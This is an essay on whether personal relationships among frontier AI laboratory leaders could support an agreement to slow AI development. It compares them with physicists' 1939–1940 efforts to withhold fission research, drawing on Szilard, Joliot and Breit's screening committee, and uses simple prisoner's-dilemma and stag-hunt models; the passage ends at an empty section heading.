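# Could personal ties among AI laboratory leaders restrain frontier AI?

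## The laboratories, their leaders and what restraint would mean

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models. The people who run them have known one another for years, as colleagues, housemates, investors and opponents in court, and several have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. This raises the question of whether such a small group could agree among themselves to hold back the dangerous work. In a partial precedent, the physicist Leo Szilard and a few allies tried in 1939 and 1940 to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, so that Nazi Germany could not learn from it. Sociologists of science call a group like theirs an "invisible college", meaning researchers at many institutions who steer a field through letters, visits and shared drafts, with no formal body over them.

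A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. A personal tie is a relationship between two people that exists apart from any contract between their companies, such as friendship, kinship, shared work or a private investment. A restraint network is a set of people whose personal ties help them agree to hold back dangerous work and keep to the agreement. The physicists tried to build one. It is much less clear whether the heads of the frontier laboratories have such a network or could form one.

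Four companies matter most as of December 2026. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and later sued it, leads SpaceXAI, the successor to his company xAI.

The fourth is Google DeepMind, and older accounts of its leadership are out of date. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive on 5 August 2026. He is now chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, told staff that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, would lead the laboratory as senior vice-president and report to Pichai.

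Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta also train large models. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, a connection Semafor noted in an item on how tight-knit AI's leaders are. Chinese developers are slightly behind the American leaders and mostly outside their social circle.

### Three things a laboratory can withhold

Withholding means choosing not to publish a result, release a model, or do a piece of work. People discussing an AI "slowdown" often treat these as the same thing, but they differ in what a laboratory gives up and in who can check that it has done so.

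The physicists went on with their experiments and tried only to keep the results out of journals. A physicist who kept quiet lost some credit for being first, and anyone could spot a breach by opening the latest issue. This kind of restraint is hard to recognise in AI. Companies already keep many of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so an unpublished finding in 2026 is weak evidence that anyone is being careful.

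A laboratory can also finish a model and decline to release it. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Amodei discussed Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and said the decision had hurt the company commercially. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not how the company uses it internally. This matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A company that keeps its best model off the market but uses it to develop the next one gives up some revenue without slowing down. A company can also release a withheld model later, but once it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no later agreement can recall it.

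Restraint can also apply to development itself. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026 after finding that an upcoming model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on. Such a pause stops particular work. Pacing is a milder restraint that slows how fast models gain capability without stopping development.

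AI leaders mostly talk about pacing. At Davos in January 2026, several of them said that slowing down would probably be better for everyone (Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*). According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. *The making of Anthropic* reports that when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, Amodei promised that it would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems".

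The AI leaders are contemplating a much more demanding form of restraint than Szilard asked for. Physicists could withhold a paper and carry on with their research. If a laboratory slows its training, it leaves expensive computers underused, has to explain the decision to investors, and gives rivals no public sign that would confirm the slowdown. Evidence about whether scientists can withhold results therefore applies only partly to whether companies can slow training.

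### What a restraint network must supply

For an agreement of this kind to work through personal ties, the people in it need six things.

1. Contact. They must be able to reach one another quickly and frankly, outside formal channels. Amodei told Chang that he has known Hassabis for 15 years and that the two companies "swap safety ideas all the time".
2. Trust. Each must believe what the others say they will do. Amodei says he left OpenAI because he could not trust its leadership, which makes this the most visible gap in the circle.
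3. A shared view of the danger. The leaders do not fully have one. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described them as clashing over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Zuckerberg told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise. To someone who thinks that, a pact among a few laboratories to hold back the best models looks like the threat itself.
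4. Power to commit one's organisation. A promise is worth only as much as the promiser's control over budgets, staff and release dates.
5. A way to notice defection, which means breaking a shared agreement to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with employee-like access inside a laboratory to check its safety practices. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that these teams would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting them in.
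6. Coverage of everyone who matters. One capable laboratory outside the agreement can undo it, and can also give everyone inside a reason to leave.

Long acquaintance can supply contact and trust, and over time it may bring two people closer to agreement about the danger. It does much less for the rest of the list. Friendship does not give anyone control of a company or reveal what a rival is running in its data centre. Nor does it extend to a laboratory in Hangzhou where nobody in the group has a friend.

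Google DeepMind shows how the power to make commitments can move away from the person who has the ties. Chang had asked Amodei how the public could expect cooperation on existential risk from people who would not hold hands on a stage. Amodei rejected the "meme that no one trusts each other", citing Hassabis, "who builds the Gemini models". About seven weeks after Bloomberg published the interview, Hassabis handed over daily operations. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab. If Peers is right, then even in June Amodei's best connection at a rival was to someone who was not running it.

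Kavukcuoglu now reports directly to Pichai, who wrote to staff that "We have to accelerate all this work". Kavukcuoglu has since called being at the frontier the top priority, and being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) remains the company's "north star", according to the Chinese newswire 财联社, in *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). He also said that Google would never give up human supervision entirely. Hassabis kept a role advising on models and working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", so he may have more time for diplomacy than before, but he would have to persuade the people who now make the decisions.

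### Amodei and Szilard

The participants themselves, Amodei above all, draw the comparison with the physicists. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) summarizes Kevin Roose's account in *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), a book that covers Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. According to this summary, Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and he has likened himself to Szilard. Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that when offered a parallel with Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, Amodei chose Szilard instead and called for checks and balances on AI.

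Szilard is an awkward choice of hero because he both advanced the bomb and tried to restrain it. He conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then urged his colleagues to keep it secret. He also drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that helped start the American bomb programme, and later fought to restrain the weapon's use. Someone who identifies with Szilard could have either the secrecy campaign or the letter in mind. VandeHei leans towards the letter. In his reading, Amodei believes he is building the bomb and must get there before reckless people do, and it is unclear whether the reckless people are in China or at OpenAI. On that reading, Amodei has a motive for speed as well as one for restraint, as Szilard did.

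Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Rhodes's book for the reasons the bomb's makers kept going, and found several that AI developers now repeat. One is that the discovery was inevitable, so abstaining would change nothing. Another is that the enemy would build the bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote in a 1940 memorandum that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They also argued that Germany might be developing one, and that the best reply was to have a similar weapon to threaten with. A shared view of the danger is on the list above because an agreement needs it, but for Frisch and Peierls, seeing the danger clearly was a reason to build the bomb.

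Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Cory Weinberg of The Information visited Rhodes and learned that Anthropic's employee book club had ordered 100 copies of his history and invited him to speak. Rhodes himself, however, is unconvinced by the alarm over AI. He told Weinberg that he was struck by the "moral panic" that greets every new technology, AI included, and that societies slowly surround such things with legal and cultural controls. His doubt is about whether AI is as dangerous as the bomb, and it leaves open whether a few people who believe that it is could act together.

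### Two answers

One reason for hope is that an agreement among four or five people is a much smaller undertaking than a treaty among nations, and these people can telephone one another. Amodei does not think that all of them need to be trustworthy. He told Chang that the trustworthy ones should band together and adopt good standards, which would make the others look bad unless they followed. The September endorsements, which came despite years of feuding, lend some support to this.

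The other answer is that rivalry and money rule out restraint, whatever the leaders feel about one another. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump stand in the way. An agreement to slow down might also be illegal under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem in terms of game theory.

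In a prisoner's dilemma between two laboratories, each chooses to hold back or to race. A laboratory might score 4 if it races while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back alone. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race and each gets 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each laboratory holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight each gives to the next round compared with the present one. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and racing now is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so restraint is the better choice if δ is at least 1/2. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.79, which requires much more patience. Embedded evaluators are therefore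 important because they can help detect racing sooner. But if a laboratory believes that the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement will pull permanently ahead, there may be no later round in which to punish anyone, and the single-game calculation applies again.

But the scores are an assumption, and those who are hopeful about personal ties have good reason to dispute them. A laboratory that races alone to something it cannot control does not score a 4. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called an all-out race "absurd" for anyone who has really taken in how much is at stake. If that 4 becomes a 2, the game is what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each laboratory does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race only if its rival races. The remaining obstacle is each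 laboratory's doubt about what the other will do, which fifteen years' acquaintance might settle.

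## How physicists tried to withhold fission research, 1935–1940

In January 1939 physicists in several countries learned of fission, in which a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron splits in two and releases energy. Leo Szilard began trying almost at once to keep further discoveries about it out of print. He failed that year, but in 1940 a committee of American physicists did roughly what he had asked for, without any order from the government. Much the same group of friends pushed for secrecy in both years, which raises the question of how much their friendship affected either result. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the story from the participants' papers and from interviews, and later historians rely on his account.

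The discovery of fission was public from the start, but nobody knew whether fission could sustain itself. Let ν be the average number of neutrons that each fission releases, and p the chance that any one of them splits another nucleus. Each fission then causes k = νp further fissions on average, and after n rounds one fission has become kⁿ. The process grows into a chain reaction if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. If ν is 2, p must exceed 0.5, which is hard to achieve because much of the surrounding material absorbs neutrons. If ν is 3.5, p only has to exceed about 0.29. The physicists argued in 1939 about whether to publish ν, and in 1940 about a measurement relevant to p.

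### Szilard's proposal to Lindemann

Szilard worried about secrecy years before he had any results to withhold. He had fled Germany for England, and in 1933 he guessed that some element might emit two particles when struck by one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein said in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) that Szilard did not expect a patent to stop the Germans, but wanted to get British military reviewers to look at the idea.

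In 1935 Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists doing dangerous experiments should share their results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Their tie was professional, as Lindemann employed Szilard from 1935 to 1938, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Szilard also predicted that most people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

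Leading British physicists were unreceptive to Szilard's call for secrecy. They thought a chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from his patents. They considered secrecy foreign to science, and even those who felt most responsible for the uses of their discoveries believed it would corrupt the work. Wellerstein judges that they had some reason to treat Szilard as a crank, because he was asking them to guard against a nuclear process that nobody had observed. His connection to Lindemann could get him a hearing, but he had no experimental evidence to present.

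### Fermi says no, and Joliot gets a letter

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from his friend Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist, while staying in Wigner's apartment in Princeton. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he immediately thought that Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, and Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, were likely to look for neutrons released by fission. Szilard then caught a fever and spent over a week in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had talked about a possible chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington.

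Szilard reached Fermi through Isidor Rabi, a physics professor at Columbia. Rabi passed on the request for secrecy and came back with Fermi's answer, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard later thought that both he and Fermi had wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down a chain reaction that would probably not happen, while he took it to mean assuming that it would. The two worked together for years without resolving this disagreement. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's recollection that they rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about how to act as war approached.

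Fermi's view was common. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) studied reactions to the discovery during 1939 in *Nuclear Fission* and found that physicists widely knew a terrible bomb was possible. Few thought hard about it, because they assumed that the next generation would build such a weapon, if anyone did.

Szilard already knew Joliot slightly. In November 1937, Joliot had written to offer him the use of a new high-voltage machine in Paris for an experiment. In early 1939, Szilard learned by chance of a telegram to another physicist from Hans von Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators, which a secretary at Columbia had opened. It described Joliot's experiments as secret. Szilard concluded that Joliot was working on fission and keeping quiet for the usual reason, to guard a result until it was ready to publish. Szilard had a different kind of secrecy in mind, and decided to write to him. According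 to Weart, Joliot's group was working on fission but had only just begun, and it is not clear what the telegram was about.

Szilard's letter to Joliot of 2 February 1939 is oddly tentative. He opened by saying he was writing only because there was a remote chance he would send a cable in some weeks, which the letter would help explain. He wrote that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals but had decided nothing. He added that everyone had so far been discreet enough to keep the idea out of the newspapers.

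Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission and asked for help for another Italian refugee scientist, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group therefore had a personal appeal from Szilard and a letter from a much more eminent physicist at the same university suggesting that the groups were still competing as usual. Nobody in Paris answered Szilard. No cable came for weeks, and Lew Kowarski, the third member of the team, later recalled that they assumed the idea had been dropped.

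### Fermi gives way to a majority

On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend, detected neutrons coming out of splitting uranium. Fermi borrowed the neutron source and detected them too, in a different experiment. The Columbia groups estimated that each fission released about two neutrons on average, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal.

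Three days later, Szilard and Fermi met in Washington with Edward Teller, another of Szilard's Hungarian friends. Szilard and Teller wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi found the idea repellent, and a long discussion did not change his opinion of the danger, but he said that this was a democracy and that he would abide by the majority. He then arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

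The arrangement ran into trouble almost at once. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi thought this left no secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to withhold his too, because Columbia could read his work while he could not read Columbia's. This ingeniously made withholding a way to put pressure on a rival, but it assumed that Joliot cared more about seeing Columbia's results than about publishing first. Fermi was unconvinced, and the two agreed to let George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decide, which took him some weeks.

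### The telegram through Halban

Szilard and his friends went ahead without waiting for Pegram. They needed someone the French would listen to. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that they asked him to send the telegram because he was a close friend of Halban's. Weisskopf had also known Halban's father well in Zurich, according to the catalogue entry for Weart (1975), *Oral history interview with Victor Frederick Weisskopf*. Halban in turn was close to Joliot. Halban's son told Kelly, in *Philippe Halban's Interview*, that the two men's relationship had at first rested on complete confidence, admiration and friendship.

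On 31 March Weisskopf cabled Halban that the American authors had agreed to delay their papers, and asked whether Joliot would do the same. Under the terms he set out, physicists would go on sending papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

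This improved on the plan of 1935, which had not addressed credit. An author who delays publication can later prove that he had the result first if an editor holds his dated manuscript. But this protects only his claim in the eventual record. In the months before then, everyone else cites, praises and funds the person who did publish.

On the same day Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, to ask whether *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* would cooperate. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac, who had married Wigner's sister, and asked him to back Blackett. The Americans were willing, he wrote, but knew their own interests might suffer if they delayed publication and scientists elsewhere did not. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly promised support, and according to a cable from Britain on 3 April, the suggestion had gone to *Nature* and the Royal Society.

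The friends talked in person to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts. He agreed to go along anyway and drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen not to publish anything on fission without consulting him first, though he apparently did not send it right away.

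Other Americans joined by word of mouth. Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois, whom Szilard had been visiting during the Munich crisis, promised secrecy. Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which Teller visited often, promised to hold back future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, was also part of the plan. He saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put a stranger who submitted something on fission neutrons in touch with the group. In about a week, friends had secured promises from laboratories in three countries through letters, cables and conversations.

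### Why the French published

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied from Paris on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They said that they had received Szilard's letter but never the promised cable, and that they had just learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts, a member of Tuve's group.

Szilard replied that Roberts had seen a small number of neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission because of radioactivity in the fragments. He considered these harmless, and added that Tuve's group had now promised to cooperate. He asked whether Joliot would delay his papers or thought everyone should publish everything. Joliot replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now regards Joliot."

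The American physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project, that Joliot refused "apparently" because the *Physical Review* had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. If Smyth was right, the failure was an accident of timing, and the plan might have worked if the organisers had reached Tuve's group a few weeks sooner.

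Weart, who had the French side's recollections, found a longer list of reasons:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The team expected others to overtake them if they held back. They could scarcely believe that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent.
- As far as they knew, the only people promoting the pact were two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have carried more weight.
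- They wanted to develop nuclear power for industry, and they feared that money for it would be harder to get if they were not first.
- They doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could stay out of German and Soviet hands, and they assumed that scientists there already understood the importance of chain reactions.

The press probably also misled the French team. In mid-March Science Service reported their discovery and wrongly described it as confirming what Roberts had already found. Roberts's delayed neutrons were a different and lesser phenomenon. If the team saw the item, as Weart thinks very likely, they would have read that Americans had found the same result first and had already told the newspapers. That would have given them reason to doubt Szilard's assurance in February that nobody was talking to the press.

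In a later interview with Kelly (*Spencer Weart's Interview*, 2018), Weart helps explain why the fear of coming second was so strong. Joliot and Irène Curie had produced the evidence for the neutron and then for the positron, and both times someone else had explained it first. When they discovered artificial radioactivity, Joliot danced around the room and said this time they were not too late. Weart describes the field as a community of friendly rivals who gladly swapped ideas and then hurried home to publish. French science was also short of money, and Joliot's group would soon offer a Belgian mining company a share in its patents in return for uranium.

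Joliot's own account was much closer to Smyth's. He wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he had been among the first to understand the reasons for delaying publication, but that papers and newspapers in France and abroad were already describing the energy fission could release. He said these were his only reasons for not waiting. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

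The letter deserves some weight because Joliot wrote it within two weeks of the decision, while the recollections that Weart used came years later. But it was a polite letter to a man he had just turned down, and he had little reason to mention funding or rivalry. The exchange of cables is better evidence. Joliot first objected to the Roberts report. Szilard explained it away and told him that the American group had joined, but Joliot still published. Smyth's explanation fits the first French cable well enough but not the last, because Joliot's second answer should have been different if the Roberts report had been the real obstacle.

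The French also had good reason to doubt that a bomb was near. The only weapon anyone could then imagine was a mass of natural uranium weighing tons, and they were right that it would not work soon, if ever. Nobody had yet thought seriously about separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235, and plutonium had not been discovered. Joliot thought a power reactor was much closer than a bomb, so he would have been giving up something valuable to prevent something he did not expect.

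### The collapse at Columbia

Pegram now decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to press. Weart says that Pegram did not know how many people Szilard and his friends had already won over outside France. Szilard gave a different explanation, which he said came from Pegram. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news had spread too far to hide. Goldhaber knew because Szilard had told him in confidence, and he had kept the secret from everyone except Rabi, who was part of the Columbia group. Pegram mistook this for a leak because Szilard and his friends had arranged everything so informally that he could not see what they had achieved.

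Szilard was also poorly placed to argue. He had no job at Columbia, only permission to do experiments there for three months, and Rabi warned him that standing alone against the group would make his position impossible.

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, closer to the Columbia estimate, but it was the French figure that made a chain reaction look likely. After *Nature* printed it on 22 April, George Thomson in Britain decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. Weart concludes that the secrecy plan came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

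The damage seems real, since official programmes in Britain and Germany followed the French paper directly. "Within an inch" is more doubtful. Even if Joliot had agreed, the pact would have depended on Fermi, who thought it absurd, and Pegram, who was undecided. It would also have required German physicists not to repeat an experiment whose importance many people could guess. Measuring ν took a strong radioactive source and considerable skill, and Weart found that only Columbia and Paris were doing it that spring. Only these two laboratories had to agree to secrecy, which might have gained months, but they failed to do so.

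Szilard took the defeat calmly. He wrote to Joliot in July that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up and that it might still be possible to stop some kinds of publication later, as a "second line of defense".

### The papers withheld in 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the neutral United States kept publishing almost as before. Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, hoped that the resulting government committee under Lyman Briggs would impose secrecy. He suggested to Briggs that a special fund should pay extra salary to young physicists who held back papers, since they had not yet made their names and were giving up more than their seniors, but nothing came of the proposal. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists could censor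 themselves.

By then Szilard had begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper showing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, would probably work, with a covering letter asking that it not be printed until he sent a telegram. He wanted to keep the result secret, but by his own account he also planned to press the government by saying he would publish unless it asked him not to and took some action on uranium. The journal never printed the paper, though the authorities declassified it after the war. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

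A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Carbon was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured its absorption and found it extremely small, which meant that a graphite reactor was feasible. Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, but Fermi lost his temper and Szilard dropped the subject. The next time Szilard called, Fermi told him that Pegram had come to see him and thought the value should not be published, and Fermi complied.

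Friendship seems to explain little of this secrecy. Szilard had worked closely with Fermi and knew him far better than he had a year earlier, but his request was no more successful than the earlier one. Fermi withheld the number because the head of his department asked him to.

Keeping Fermi's carbon measurement secret may have mattered a great deal. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed a substantial share of neutrons, probably because their graphite was impure. With no access to Fermi's figure, they couldn't check their own against it. They gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, but never got enough of it. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to England, made a similar mistake, but because they were on the Allied side, they could eventually compare their figure with Fermi's.

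Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and the evidence supports little more than that. Fermi's number would have given German physicists good reason to suspect their graphite and try again. A working reactor would have given them a route to plutonium, but they would still have had to build a large reactor, extract the plutonium and design a bomb, in wartime and with a small project. All that Germany clearly lost was a cheaper and faster way to a reactor.

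In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written predicting that uranium-238, the common isotope, would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and that this element should itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of it. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, implying that there was an official effort to withhold such work. There was none yet, but Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper. He had approached Szilard as someone working on the same problem, and the hint of authority helped persuade him.

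One important paper was still published. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and did not see the connection with fission. They had not broken a promise. A scheme that relies on an author's conscience works only if the author knows that the result is dangerous. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication, and their protests helped win the argument for screening papers centrally.

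### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up the screening. He told Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, that he had first met Szilard and Wigner in Berlin, and that long discussions, particularly with Szilard, had convinced him the problem was serious. Unlike Szilard, Breit was a new member of the National Academy of Sciences and sat on a committee of its National Research Council, where he proposed that the Council control what American journals printed about fission. Some members were sceptical, and at least one later told him he had been right.

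Accounts differ on when Breit made his proposal. Smyth dates it to a meeting in April 1940, and Weart to around the beginning of June. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II* describes a proposal in the spring and a formal committee in June, which probably explains the difference.

When an editor received a paper that might be sensitive, he sent it to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the parent committee. Breit usually circulated it by mail among his subcommittee, which included Pegram, Wigner, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey. They decided whether it was safe to print, and Breit told the editor. Physicists who needed a withheld paper for their own work could still read it. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with the original date on each and an acknowledgment of the authors'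 public spirit.

The editors agreed, and within weeks American journals had stopped publishing on fission, except for papers that the committee thought harmless. Within a year the parent committee had 237 journals cooperating, in every field that touched on defence, though no law required them to. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one for lack of new research that was not secret. Part of the decline came from physicists leaving for war work, and Smyth notes that the flow of papers to the committee soon almost stopped. The system never had to hold back a large and ambitious field for years. Authors did have to wait for credit, though, and in 1945 Smyth was still hoping that they would get it after the war.

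### What had changed since 1939

The obvious difference is the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing what remained of the French army. War in Europe was not enough by itself, since American physicists kept publishing for more than half a year after it began. But the war made physicists willing to accept a system for withholding research once someone with the right position offered one.

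In 1939 the French had seen the request to withhold fission research as an unusual one from two refugees. In 1940 Breit could make it through a committee of the National Research Council, which wrote to journal editors. Largely the same physicists were behind the idea, and officials still held their origins against them. According to Szilard, Briggs dissolved a technical group on uranium at its first meeting in June 1940 because a later congressional inquiry might object to members who were not long-standing American citizens.

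Control of the journals probably mattered most. Szilard's friends had needed a separate promise from every laboratory, and one refusal ended the effort. Breit needed the cooperation of journal editors, who were few, easy to find and not competing for discoveries. The editors could also stop papers by physicists who had never heard of the danger, such as McMillan. Physicists who disliked the policy had almost nowhere else in the country to publish.

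Giving one committee the power to hold back all the American papers also made the promise of credit worth more. Before 1940, Weisskopf's telegram had already offered to protect priority by holding dated manuscripts with the journals. But this was little comfort to Joliot if Columbia or anyone else might publish the same result and collect the praise and the funding. Once the committee controlled publication, a physicist who kept quiet no longer expected to see a rival in print the following month. He still had to delay his own publication, but Breit promised that his paper would eventually appear, with thanks.

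The task was also smaller by 1940, which makes that year's example less encouraging than it first looks. Joliot had said in 1939 that he would accept an agreement that covered every laboratory likely to work on the question. Nobody had to negotiate one in 1940, because wartime secrecy had already silenced the British, the French and the Germans. Breit had to organise physicists in only one country, and most of them feared the same enemy. He never had to win over a foreign competitor, as Szilard had tried and failed to do.

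In 1939, physicists used their friendships to get the proposal to England and France within days, bring in colleagues who had doubts, and reach Joliot through a man he trusted. But Joliot still had as much to lose by waiting, and Halban, who was Weisskopf's friend, did not make the decision. In 1940, friendship helped mainly at the start, in the conversations that persuaded Breit. After that, the system for withholding research worked without Szilard, even on people who had never met him. When Breit wrote to the physicists he wanted to involve, he left Szilard out because of the prejudice against him.

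## How the laboratory leaders know one another, and where they fell out

Several leaders of the frontier laboratories met before they had much to compete over, as Szilard and his friends did. Most of what outsiders know about these relationships comes from books and newspaper reports based on interviews, and the people interviewed often remember the same events differently.

### DeepMind's first backers

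Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. LittleSis, a public database of ties among powerful people, lists DeepMind's early owners as Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the entrepreneur Scott Banister and the firm Horizons Ventures.

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes these relationships, and a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes and summarises it at length. Thiel invested in DeepMind partly because the idea was so unfashionable, and by late 2012 he thought the company too expensive and too mainstream to put more money in. Musk boasted about his own stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind in 2014. Facebook offered more, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who he thought did not see that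 AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

Musk also tried to buy DeepMind and took the rejection badly. In Mallaby's account, he said he wanted to safeguard it for humanity, but once he had lost, he wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. He called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. But Musk had a reason besides pride to dislike the sale to Google, since he has often said that he fears AI under the control of a big corporation. He also reacted strongly to Page's view that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Hassabis mainly wanted enough computing power, which Google could credibly promise, whereas it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel.

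In these years, personal ties brought DeepMind money and a buyer but did nothing to slow the work. Musk's boast may have helped bring about the laboratory's sale to an owner he distrusted.

### A safety board with future rivals on it

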